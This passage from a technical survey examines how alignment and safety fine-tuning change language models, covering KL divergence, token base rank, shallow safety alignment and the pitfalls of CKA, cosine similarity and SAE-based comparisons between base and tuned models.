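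The measured shift depends on the prompts as much as on the text. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to assess the safety of a request before answering it. The reverse KL between the trained model and its starting point stayed high throughout the answer on safety prompts and very low on general prompts. An average over both sets would mostly reflect the proportion of each. The choice of prompts is especially important when KL is used to predict forgetting, because the prompts then have to resemble the tasks the model might forget.

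### Distance as part of the training objective

RLHF applies a KL penalty to each token of a sampled answer to discourage the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. The penalty is β times the log-ratio of the token's probability under the model in training to its probability under the reference model. A token with probability 0.8 under the model in training and 0.2 under the reference model gets a penalty of 1.39β. The sum of these penalties over an answer, averaged over many samples, approaches β times the KL between whole answers.

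The KL penalty coefficient β limits how far the optimal model can move from the reference model. The reference model has a KL of zero from itself, so it has no penalty. The optimal model must do at least as well after its own penalty is subtracted, so β · KL can't exceed its gain in expected reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that gain is at most 1 and the KL is at most 1/β, which is 10 nats per answer when β is 0.1 and 1,000 nats when β is 0.001.

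Recent training runs often use a very small β. For each prompt, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) samples several answers and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with β at 0.001 to train models on reasoning problems derived from programming contests. In their run with Qwen3-8B, the smoothed KL from the reference stayed below 0.004 throughout training. If this is an average per token, as is usual, an answer of 1,330 tokens (the mean length by the end) would be about 5 nats from the reference. That is far below the ceiling of about 1,000 nats, so the penalty probably did little to keep the model close.

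*Sparse but Critical* reports similar results. The Qwen team compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The version trained with DAPO, a method with no KL penalty, still had a JS divergence from the base model near zero at more than 83 per cent of positions. For SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained version, the figure was more than 98 per cent. Constraints seem to matter, but a model can stay close to its starting point at most positions even without a KL penalty. Part of the reason may be that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, which its predictions already fit fairly well. Developers also use low learning rates and limit the size of each update.

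### Would the base model have picked the same token?

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used a simpler measure that needs only a ranking of tokens. The tuned model first writes an answer, always taking its most probable token. At each position, the researchers then give the base model the question and the tuned model's answer so far. The *base rank* is the rank of the tuned model's next token among the base model's predictions. A position is *unshifted* if the base rank is 1, *marginal* if it is 2 or 3, and *shifted* if it is 4 or higher.

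When Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 1,000 prompts, 77.7 per cent of tokens were at unshifted positions, and 92.2 per cent were at unshifted or marginal ones. They also compared Vicuna and Mistral Instruct, which had gone through SFT only, with their base models, and found that 5 to 7 per cent of positions were shifted across the three pairs. The shifted tokens were mostly words that organise an answer or introduce a refusal or warning, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". In an answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length were at unshifted positions.

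These figures became the standard evidence that alignment training changes little, but base rank discards a lot of information. In the three-token example above, the tuned model's most likely token, "Sorry", has a base rank of 2, so the position counts as marginal even though 60 per cent of the probability has moved. If a base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the tuned model gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the position counts as unshifted because the same token is most likely in both models. But the reverse KL is 0.81 nats, and the tuned model has lost nearly all its variety at that position. Base rank therefore can't detect the narrowing that text comparisons found in tuned models.

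Base rank also needs a null comparison. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough one, though it was written for a different purpose. It compares a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length with a 1.5-billion-parameter instruction-following model. On mathematics and science problems, after the opening of the answer, the small model's top choice matched the large model's token about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, even though the models differ about twentyfold in size and were trained very differently. An agreement of 77.7 per cent between a base model and its tuned version is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than it may seem, because much of any text is easy to predict from the preceding words. Mathematical text may be easier still, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable.

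Zhang and colleagues applied the method to models after further training by SFT and by GRPO:

| Further training | Unshifted (%) | Marginal (%) | Shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9 | 15.6 | 5.5 |
| GRPO | 95.1 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

SFT shifted more than 25 times as many positions as GRPO. Its shifted tokens included many words from task descriptions and formatting, such as "requested", "allowed" and "output", while GRPO's included "count", "sum" and "determined". Zhang and colleagues infer that SFT taught the models how to present a solution and GRPO improved their reasoning. This inference is less certain than the counts, because a model can use a word like "sum" without doing any addition.

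The comparison doesn't isolate the training method either. SFT used five times GRPO's learning rate, ran for about 1,500 steps against 190, and trained the model to imitate answers that another model had helped to write. Zhang and colleagues' "base" models, Qwen3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, had apparently already been through post-training. The table therefore describes two further training stages, not the full distance from a pretrained model. In a more controlled comparison starting from Qwen2.5-32B, the Qwen team also found that SFT changed substantially more positions than DAPO, so the direction of the difference is probably reliable.

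### Is alignment superficial?

Lin and colleagues read their results as support for the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it which subdistribution of formats to use when interacting with users. Zhou and colleagues proposed the hypothesis earlier in 2023, after training a capable assistant called LIMA on only 1,000 examples.

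This is a claim about where abilities come from, and base rank can't settle it by counting how many tokens changed, because even a few shifted tokens can determine the rest of an answer. Suppose 6 per cent of the positions in a 400-token answer are shifted. To produce the same answer, the base model would have to generate 24 tokens that it gives a low probability. If that probability is 0.05 for each token, the chance of generating all 24 is about 10⁻³¹. Base rank doesn't reflect this because it is always calculated with the tuned model's earlier tokens already in the prefix.

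Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much the opening of an answer affects its safety. The base model Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers began its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share fell to 2.1 per cent. For Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. These results support the hypothesis, since a few tokens account for almost the whole difference in safety in this test and the base models could already continue a refusal.

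The effect extends beyond refusals. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) let a large base model write most of an answer, but had a small tuned model supply the next word whenever the base model was unsure. About 10 per cent of the tokens came from the small model. Over eleven benchmarks, Llama 2 70B scored 33.8 alone and 57.9 with a 7B chat model assisting it, compared with 56.7 for the 70B chat model. When the task was to join the last letters of words, Gemma 2 27B solved 6.7 per cent of problems alone and the 2B model assisting it solved 4.7 per cent alone, but together they solved 86 per cent.

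These gains suggest that the large base models already had much of the ability and failed because they didn't start or organise their answers well. The tuned model's contribution was not necessarily trivial, though. Choosing when to begin working step by step may take only a handful of tokens, but without it the model gets most of the puzzles wrong.

In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen team tested whether sparse token changes explain the gains from reinforcement learning by swapping tokens between the base and trained models. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens as the base model wrote progressively recovered the trained model's accuracy gains. When the team did the reverse, a similarly small number of base-model tokens brought the trained model's accuracy back down to the base level. At the positions that changed most, training mainly moved probability between tokens that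 were already plausible under the base model. A sparse change can account for a large improvement in problem-solving, so a low count of shifted tokens is poor evidence that nothing important changed.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, replaced the count with a more precise test. They define *superficial knowledge* as whatever a model can gain by changing only its final linear layer, which turns the last activation vector into logits. They froze everything else in a Llama 2 base model and trained an addition to this layer to make its output probabilities match the chat model's.

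| Test | 7B base | 7B with new final layer | 7B chat | 13B base | 13B with new final layer | 13B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 66% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics, correct | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative | 34% | 66% | 68% | 23% | 55% | 71% |

On average, the new final layer recovered all of the safety gains, 78 per cent of the gain in truthfulness and 58 per cent of the gain in mathematics. In one example, the base model with the new layer had learned to set out a word problem in steps, but it added 204, 160 and 330 and got 894. The chat model got the correct answer, 694.

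"Superficial" may be a misleading name for this layer, which contains about 131 million weights in Llama 2 7B. The layer can only reweight information from earlier layers, so its success on safety means the base model's last activation vectors already contained enough information to tell when a refusal was appropriate. That fits the claim that pretraining supplies most of what refusals need. The mathematics results count against the stronger view that alignment training changes only style, although some of the remaining gap might come from imperfect imitation of the chat model rather than missing ability.

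For the chat models of 2023, the hypothesis describes refusals and answer format well and mathematics less well. It is harder to apply to recent reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In the run by Zhang and colleagues described above, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on their own reasoning benchmark rose from 41 to 51 per cent. GRPO shifted only 0.2 per cent of positions in their token analysis, far fewer than Lin and colleagues found for chat models. Judged by the share of shifted tokens alone, this training would count as more superficial than chat training, despite the gain in accuracy. Other researchers look for superficiality in the weights instead, by measuring how few directions the update uses.

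### Where in the answer the change falls

Several studies find the largest changes at the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues averaged the KL divergence at each position over 1,000 prompts, and it fell as the answer went on. The base model gave the tuned model's tokens higher probability later in the answer, and soon after the fifth token their average rank in the base model's predictions was below 5. Chen and colleagues found that the base and chat distributions differed most over roughly the first ten tokens. Their new final layer removed nearly all of the divergence in those first tokens but left some at later positions, so the later changes were smaller but harder to reproduce by changing only the final layer.

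To study safety training, Qi and colleagues paired each of 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer written by a separate model. They then computed the reverse KL between the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B at each position in the answer. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later, a pattern they call *shallow safety alignment*.

Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", so it almost never writes the harmful answers on which the researchers compared the models. A low KL at the fiftieth token means that safety training barely changed what the model predicts after 49 tokens of a harmful answer. This test doesn't measure how much the model changed at the fiftieth token of an answer it would normally give.

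Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. People who write example answers rarely begin with harmful content and then refuse. In RLHF the model samples its own answers, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it is seldom trained on the later tokens of a harmful answer.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. In SFT, the upward push on the correct token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the model's current probability for that token. A refusal's first word might have a probability of 0.02, which makes the push 0.98. If a later word has a probability of 0.99, because the answer is already plainly a refusal, the push is only 0.01. Training then changes the opening, and the rest of the refusal comes from what the base model already does.

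To check the premise, Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in two Llama base models on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, well below the near-certainty that the proof assumes. A token with a probability of 0.5 still gets half of the largest possible push, and an answer has many more late tokens than early ones. The argument therefore explains why training favours the start of an answer, but not why it would leave the rest unchanged.

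The effects of position and vocabulary are also easy to confuse. "Sorry" usually appears at the start of an answer, so a high divergence at "Sorry" could come from the word or from its position. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the two. It measures divergence as the average of forward and reverse KL, which would be 1.00 nats in the three-token example. For each frequent token, it subtracts the average divergence of all tokens at the same positions from the token's own average. The remainder is the divergence due to the token rather than its position. The paper compares a model with and without an extra prompt, but the method would work equally well for a base model and its tuned version.

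### Answers in which the change continues

Divergence often peaks early in an answer, but how it changes after that depends on the training. In *Sparse but Critical*, the average divergence after reinforcement learning was highest at the start, fell through the middle and rose slightly near the end, where the model formats its result and ends the answer. Individual answers followed this pattern only loosely, with high divergence at scattered positions throughout. After SFT on the same base model, divergence was again highest at the start but stayed elevated across the whole answer.

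Models trained to reason at length depart further from the early pattern. Li, Yang and colleagues measured the share of positions where their 32B reasoning model and a 1.5B non-reasoning model preferred different tokens. This share dropped to about 0.2 after the opening, then rose to about 0.3 and stayed there. Size alone doesn't explain the rise, because a small reasoning model from the same family disagreed with the large one much less and showed no such increase. The disagreements clustered at the beginnings of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Averaging by position in the answer hides this clustering, so Li and colleagues also averaged by position in the sentence and found that the rate fell from about 0.4 to 0.15 over the first few tokens.

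Some safety methods from 2026 deliberately change predictions beyond the opening. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to write an assessment of the conversation, then a decision, then its response. The versions with and without this training diverged throughout the assessment and most strongly near the decision, after which the divergence gradually disappeared. The change is still limited to one part of the output, but that part contains the model's judgement about the request rather than a stock apology.

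*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a different measure, suppression, which is the unaligned model's log-probability for the next token minus the aligned model's at each position of an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, mean suppression across models was 3.3 with a standard training method and 9.0 with the paper's staged method. On a geometric average, the standard method made the tokens of unsafe answers about 27 times less likely, and the staged method made them about 8,000 times less likely.

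The figure of 3.3 seems to conflict with the finding that standard safety training hardly affects later tokens, but part of the conflict may come from the use of different measures. Suppose an unsafe token's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.011 and the other tokens rise in proportion. The suppression is 3.3, but the reverse KL is only about 0.3 nats because it weights each token by its probability under the tuned model, which is now low for the unsafe token. The two studies also used different models and training data, so their curves alone can't show which method's effects extend further into an answer.

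Sun and colleagues used the same KL divergence as Qi and colleagues and found that it stayed high throughout answers to safety prompts. Their method rewards a model for reasoning about the risk before it responds, so we would expect the change to extend past the opening. But their average at each position includes only the answers long enough to reach it. If long answers come mostly from prompts that call for more safety reasoning, the average could stay high at late positions even if the divergence falls within every answer. Plotting a fixed set of long answers from start to finish would remove this problem.

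## How similar are the internal representations, and do similar outputs guarantee it?

Two models can assign nearly the same probabilities to every next token and still compute them differently. To compare the computations, researchers run both models on the same text, record the activations at a chosen layer and score how similar the two sets are. Studies of fine-tuning mostly use cosine similarity and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which can give completely different results for the same pair of models.

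### What cosine similarity and CKA ignore

Cosine similarity compares the vectors one pair at a time. If the base model computes the vector b_i for input i and the tuned model computes t_i, the score is

cosine = average over i of (b_i · t_i) / (‖b_i‖ ‖t_i‖)

where b_i · t_i is the dot product and ‖b_i‖ is the length of the vector.

CKA compares how the two models arrange a whole set of inputs. Let X be a matrix with one row of base activations per input and Y the same for the tuned model, and subtract from every column its mean. In the linear version that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for neural networks,

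CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

where the length of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An equivalent recipe is easier to picture. For each model, make a table of the dot products between every pair of centred activations, treat the two tables as two long vectors, and take their cosine. CKA is high when inputs that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other, wherever in the space that happens to be.

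Suppose the base model's activations for four inputs are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

| What fine-tuning does to these activations | Cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Rotates all four by 90 degrees | 0 | 1 |
| Adds (0, 10) to each | 0.10 | 1 |
| Doubles all four | 1 | 1 |
| Doubles only the first | 1 | 0.94 |

CKA stays at 1 if the representations are rotated, because rotation doesn't change the dot products between inputs. It also stays at 1 if the same constant is added to every representation, because centring removes the constant.

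Cosine similarity can also miss a change that CKA detects. Suppose a model receives a harmful and a harmless request, each in English and in French. The base model's activations are (10, 1) for both English requests and (10, −1) for both French ones, so it groups the requests by language. After fine-tuning, they are (10, 1) for the harmful requests and (10, −1) for the harmless ones. The average cosine similarity is 0.99 because the large first coordinate is unchanged, but CKA is 0 because the model now groups the requests by harm instead of by language.

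Networks trained from different random starts don't share a coordinate system, so a useful similarity score has to ignore rotations. Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to do this, but they argued against ignoring every invertible linear map, as some older scores do. When the vectors have more coordinates than there are inputs, some invertible linear map turns almost any set of activations into any other, so a score that ignores all such maps is the same for every pair of models.

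There is much less reason to ignore rotations when comparing a base model with its own tuned version. The two models start with the same coordinates, and each layer depends on its input lying in particular directions. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) points out that trained models don't tolerate arbitrary rotations of their activations, even though CKA treats the rotated versions as identical. A constant shift, which CKA also ignores, can matter just as much for behaviour, so anyone who reports CKA should also report the shift in the average activation.

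Both scores also make moderate changes look tiny. At a cosine of 0.98, the tuned vector is about 11 degrees from the base vector, and its component at right angles to the base vector is about a fifth of its length. CKA behaves the same way because it is a cosine between tables of dot products. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves that 1 − CKA is at most 2ε², where ε is the relative change in the table, so a 10 per cent change can't push CKA below 0.98. In the toy networks of *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), even weight vectors with a cosine of about 0.997 to the correct ones were distorted enough to make predictions worse.

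### Where CKA goes wrong

Unrelated activations can get the high CKA scores mentioned earlier because the angles between random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost all close to right angles. Each table therefore has large numbers on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so any two such tables look alike. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximation of the score that simplifies to p/(p + n + 1) for two unrelated random sets of n vectors with p coordinates each. At 4,096 coordinates, the score is 0.98 with 100 inputs and still 0.29 with 10,000.

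Murphy and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with recordings of people's brain activity. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the images hardly changed ordinary CKA. Debiased CKA, which uses an unbiased estimate of the same quantity and can fall slightly below zero, dropped to about zero on shuffled and random data. For one type of recording, debiased CKA was close to zero even when the recordings were in the correct order, so the ordinary score had not reflected a detectable match. Debiasing takes almost no extra work, so there is little reason not to use it.

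More inputs don't cure CKA's sensitivity to a few points that move far. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, copied a set of activations, moved some of the points in one direction, and worked out the CKA between original and copy as the distance grows without limit:

CKA → ρ/(1 − ρ) · (‖mean of the unmoved points‖² / average squared length) · √D

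Here ρ is the share of points left in place, and D estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively fill. The formula also covers a single outlier, because after centring, moving one point away is the same as moving all the others the opposite way. With 1,000 inputs, an outlier of average length before the move, and D at 25, the limit is roughly 0.001 × 1 × 5 = 0.005. CKA can therefore fall almost to zero even though the other 999 activations are identical in the two sets.

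This matters for alignment because safety training might well do something similar, such as moving harmful requests in a direction that leads to refusal. Suppose half of the test prompts are harmful, fine-tuning moves all the harmful ones far in one direction, and the squared length of the harmless prompts' mean is 2 per cent of the average squared length. With D at 25 again, CKA approaches 0.10. Yet CKA is 1 on the harmless prompts alone, because none of them has moved, and also 1 on the harmful prompts alone, because they have all moved by the same amount. The same fine-tune can therefore look drastic or negligible depending on the mixture of prompts.

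The move needn't affect behaviour at all. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of movement, the move doesn't change that layer's output. Davari and colleagues also describe an optimisation procedure that substantially raises or lowers CKA while keeping the network's outputs almost the same. They cite earlier work by Ding and colleagues that found the opposite failure. Removing directions along which activations varied little barely changed CKA, but it made simple classifiers trained on the activations significantly less accurate.

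### Which layers does supervised fine-tuning change?

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and SFT checkpoints of OLMo 2 at four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and of Mistral 7B. They chose these families because the developers had released versions trained with SFT but without preference training. To compute CKA, they used 1,000 inputs per benchmark and averaged each input's activations over its tokens.

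In the 32B model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The distance between the two models' average activations was below 1 in most layers and exceeded 12 at the end. Zhao and colleagues conclude that SFT changes the last layers most, while the middle layers, from roughly 20 to 80 per cent of the depth, are stable.

The ordering is probably right, but the values are hard to interpret. The study uses uncorrected CKA, and the 32B model's vectors have 5,120 coordinates. At that size, Murphy's approximation gives a CKA of 0.84 on 1,000 random inputs. Real activations are less spread out than random ones, so the true floor may be much lower, but without a test on shuffled inputs we can't tell where 0.94 falls between that floor and 1. Averaging over tokens could also hide changes that affect only a few of them.

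Part of the change in the late layers may be the change in outputs, measured one step earlier. Each layer adds its result to a running vector, so changes in earlier layers carry through to the last ones. The prediction also forms in these last layers. When Zhao and colleagues predicted the next token from each layer of the 32B model, accuracy stayed under 5 per cent for the first 50 layers and rose above 60 per cent on one benchmark within the last 14.

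The pattern doesn't seem specific to alignment either. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. CKA again changed most in about the last tenth of the layers. These narrow tasks provide a rough baseline, and the results suggest that fine-tuning usually produces large changes in the last layers. To attribute a change to alignment training specifically, a study would have to find a layer profile that differs from this one.

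### High cosine similarity, different features

Chopra (2026) argues in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* that a high cosine similarity hides a large change. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B IT separately on four datasets. The model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures the effect of further training. Three of the datasets supplied 2,000 examples each: WildJailbreak, which taught the model to refuse harmful requests; GSM8K, which contains math word problems; and MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The fourth, a tool-calling dataset, supplied 50.

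Chopra compared the model's activations on held-out texts before and after training. He then passed both sets of activations through the same sparse autoencoder (SAE), trained on the original model, and compared the resulting lists of 262,144 feature strengths. Each cell gives the cosine similarity between the raw activations, then the cosine similarity between the SAE features.

| Training data | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 of 26 |
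|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

Chopra reasons that since the SAE stayed frozen, any difference in its features reflects a real change in the model. This is true in the narrow sense that identical activations would give identical features. But a large drop in the second number doesn't necessarily mean a large change in the model, because an SAE can magnify small differences in at least two ways.

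One is the threshold. This SAE sets a feature's strength to exactly zero unless it exceeds a learned cut-off. Suppose five features each have a cut-off of 1, and their strengths before it is applied are 3, 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Fine-tuning changes these to 3, 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1. The cosine between the two lists is 0.99, but it falls to 0.79 once the cut-off sets every value below 1 to zero. Two features have switched off and two have switched on, although no strength changed by more than 0.2 before the cut-off was applied.

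The SAE also subtracts a constant vector from the activations before encoding them. If both models' activations share a large common part, this subtraction alone lowers the cosine. In the earlier example with English and French requests, removing the shared first coordinate lowers the average cosine from 0.99 to 0 without any SAE. Chopra could test this explanation by subtracting the average activation from both sets and recomputing the raw cosine.

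Two further checks would help separate hidden change from SAE error. The first is to compare how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activations from its features before and after fine-tuning. If reconstruction is much worse afterwards, the features no longer describe the model properly. The second is to add a random vector of the same size as the fine-tuning shift to the original activations. If feature similarity then also falls to about 0.7, the drop reflects the SAE's sensitivity and is little evidence of what fine-tuning did. Chopra reports neither check. He finds the same pattern with SAEs of three sizes, but they all use the same kind of threshold and were trained on the same model.

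As training on MultiNLI went from 400 to 2,000 examples, the angle implied by the raw cosine at layer 22 grew from about 14 to 16 degrees, while the angle implied by the SAE cosine grew from about 42 to 56. The SAE angle grew by a third and the raw angle by less than a fifth, so the SAE may be particularly sensitive to some of the directions in which the activations moved. The change is probably real and was already visible in the raw cosine, since a value of 0.960 implies a perpendicular component more than a quarter as long as the vector. It is unknown how much of the remaining gap between the two angles reflects meaningful features.

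Chopra's claim that safety training acts mainly on early layers looks weaker. He bases it on the number of features that switched on or off, which was 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But his method keeps ten features for each direction of change it identifies, so the difference mostly reflects the fact that it identified three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By both cosine scores, the refusal data changed layer 22 much more than layer 7, as the other datasets did.

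### Can two models agree in their outputs and differ inside?

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a very small KL divergence between a tuned model and its base is not enough to guarantee that their activations are similar.

Their result covers models that compute probabilities as

p(y|x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Σ_y′ exp( f(x) · g(y′) )

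For a language model, x is the text so far, f(x) is the last activation vector, y is a possible next token and g(y) is that token's vector in the final linear layer. The functions f and g can be anything that an arbitrarily large network could compute.

Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models with almost identical output probabilities whose last activations are not almost linearly related. An earlier theorem does guarantee a linear relationship when the outputs match exactly. If two models give identical probabilities for every text and token, and their vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map takes one model's last activations to the other's.

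Two models can have similar outputs but different internal representations. Suppose the first model has four tokens, "cat", "dog", "ship" and "car", whose vectors lie in that order around a circle of radius r, a quarter turn apart. The activation for any text that should continue with "cat" has length 1 and points in the direction of the "cat" vector, and likewise for the other tokens. In the second model, "dog" and "ship" swap positions, and the activations for their texts move with them. Both models still predict the right token. Their probabilities differ only for the unlikely tokens, because "dog" is next to "cat" in the first model and opposite it in the second.

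At r = 3, each model gives the right token a probability of 0.91, and the KL divergence between the models is 0.13 nats. At r = 10, both models give the right token almost all the probability, and the KL is 0.0005 nats. But the activations don't change between r = 3 and r = 10. Their average cosine and their CKA both stay at 0.5, and no linear map turns one model's activations into the other's. In their own simulation, Nielsen and colleagues reduced the KL from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats while a standard measure of linear similarity stayed at or below 0.001.

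This happens because KL, as described in the previous section, gives very little weight to tokens that are improbable under both models, even though the relations between those tokens help determine how the activations are arranged. Nielsen and colleagues define the *log-likelihood variance distance*, which compares log-probabilities without weighting them by probability, so an unlikely token counts as much as a likely one. For each token, it takes the log-probability under each model, rescales the two to a common spread, and measures how much their difference varies from text to text. It then repeats the calculation with texts and tokens exchanged and takes the largest value. In the simulation, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL fell almost to zero.

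If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the models' last activations after a suitable linear transformation, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of coordinates. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, this guarantee is informative only if ε is below about 0.00012. Even the small image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained were too far apart for the bound to apply. Two of those classifiers had almost the same test loss but had put the "truck" images between different neighbours, much as in the construction. They illustrate that equal accuracy allows different representations, but their KL of about 1.1 nats is too large to illustrate that a small KL does too.

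The theorem proves that two networks can have a small KL divergence between their outputs and still have dissimilar representations. It doesn't show that fine-tuning, which starts at the base model and takes small steps, would ever produce such a pair. Swapping the places of "dog" and "ship" means moving whole groups of activations past each other, and the model would probably make worse predictions along the way, which training would counteract. A tuned model's activations are therefore likely to resemble its base model's because of their common origin and the small updates, but a small KL alone doesn't guarantee that resemblance.

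The theorem also covers only the last activations and the final linear layer. Nielsen and colleagues say that extending it to earlier layers would first require results about when outputs determine those layers, which is an open problem. The theorem doesn't address changes that are small by CKA but important. The activations of Kaplan's fine-tunes on medical advice changed while their default answers looked the same, which is a more practical warning than the swapped clusters. Those models all had the same starting point, so a common origin doesn't make output measurements a substitute for internal ones.

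### Do the scores track what a model does?

A representational score is more useful if it falls when behaviour changes. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested 24 such scores on language, image and graph models. In one of their six tests, they trained several classifiers that differed only in their random seed. For every pair, they measured the similarity of the last-layer activations and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities. A good score should rank pairs as less similar when their divergence is higher.

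For BERT, an older language model, CKA had a rank correlation of 0.48 with output similarity on a sentiment task. The best measure reached 0.56, and one of the older measures that Kornblith and colleagues had criticised had a correlation of −0.32. When the test used differences in accuracy instead of individual predictions, CKA's correlation was −0.06, so it did not indicate which models performed differently. Another test checks whether a measure can distinguish models that learned to rely on a planted shortcut to different degrees. On a scale up to 1, CKA scored 0.38 in the language example, and no measure scored above 0.64. This is discouraging for auditors, who often want to detect such differences.

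Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. This supports using it for language models, but the output tests don't compare a model before and after alignment training, and the BERT models had separate pretraining runs. Because of those separate runs, the benchmark doesn't include the plain cosine that Chopra used, which makes sense only when the two models share coordinates. The best available indication is a correlation of 0.48 between sibling classifiers, which leaves most of the variation in outputs unexplained.

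*Model stitching* is a more direct approach. It feeds the activations from the first part of one network into the second part of another, usually through a small trained layer, and tests whether the combined network still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) favours stitching partly because a loss in accuracy has an intuitive meaning and a CKA value does not. The two approaches can give conflicting results. In the stitching experiments of *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, some connecting layers preserved performance well even though CKA dropped markedly.

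A base model and its tuned version can exchange blocks of layers without a connecting layer. When Zhao and colleagues did this with OLMo 2 13B, replacing the first or last fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. Replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. They see a consistent trend across models and datasets, but effects this small could easily be noise, and one wouldn't expect SFT to change MMLU scores much. Measuring refusals or instruction-following after the exchange would be more informative.

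A layer that changes a lot may still contribute little to the task. To study this, Li, Sen and colleagues estimated how much each connection inside their fine-tuned models contributed. They replaced the key words of an input with a mask and recorded how each component's activation changed. They then used gradients to estimate how much that change, passed along one connection, would reduce the model's preference for the right answer. To check these estimates, they substituted the activations from the masked input on the 400 highest-ranked connections. Performance fell by 79 to 86 per cent, compared with 44 to 67 per cent for 400 random connections.

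The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, and these were often not the layers whose attention patterns had changed most. Li and colleagues call the relationship weak but give no correlation coefficient. Their method also measures which connections matter for performing the task, not which ones account for the difference that fine-tuning made. If the base model already represented "tedious" as negative in an early layer, and fine-tuning only taught it to answer with a label, the early layer would count as important without having changed. To find the layers responsible for a new behaviour, one could copy the tuned model's activations into the base model one layer at a time and see when the behaviour appears.

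Zhao and colleagues' training experiments support the same caution. They trained only a small set of added weights, placed either in one part of the model or across all layers, and kept the number of trainable weights about the same. On GSM8K, the 7B model got 37.5 per cent right with the added weights in one fifth of the layers, away from both ends, and 28 per cent with them spread over all layers. The 1B model got 13.5 per cent with them in only the last fifth and 19 per cent with them in all layers, even though the last layers change most in ordinary SFT.

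## What can be read from differences in activations?

CKA and cosine similarity each reduce two sets of activations to a single number. Subtracting one set from the other keeps more information, because the result has a direction as well as a size. For a text x, researchers take the two models' activations at the same layer and token and compute

δ(x) = h_tuned(x) − h_base(x)

Let δ be the difference between the two models' activations on the same text. Researchers can average δ over many texts to get one vector for the change those texts have in common, or they can decompose the differences into several directions. Both approaches require the two models to share coordinates, as a base model and its tuned version do.

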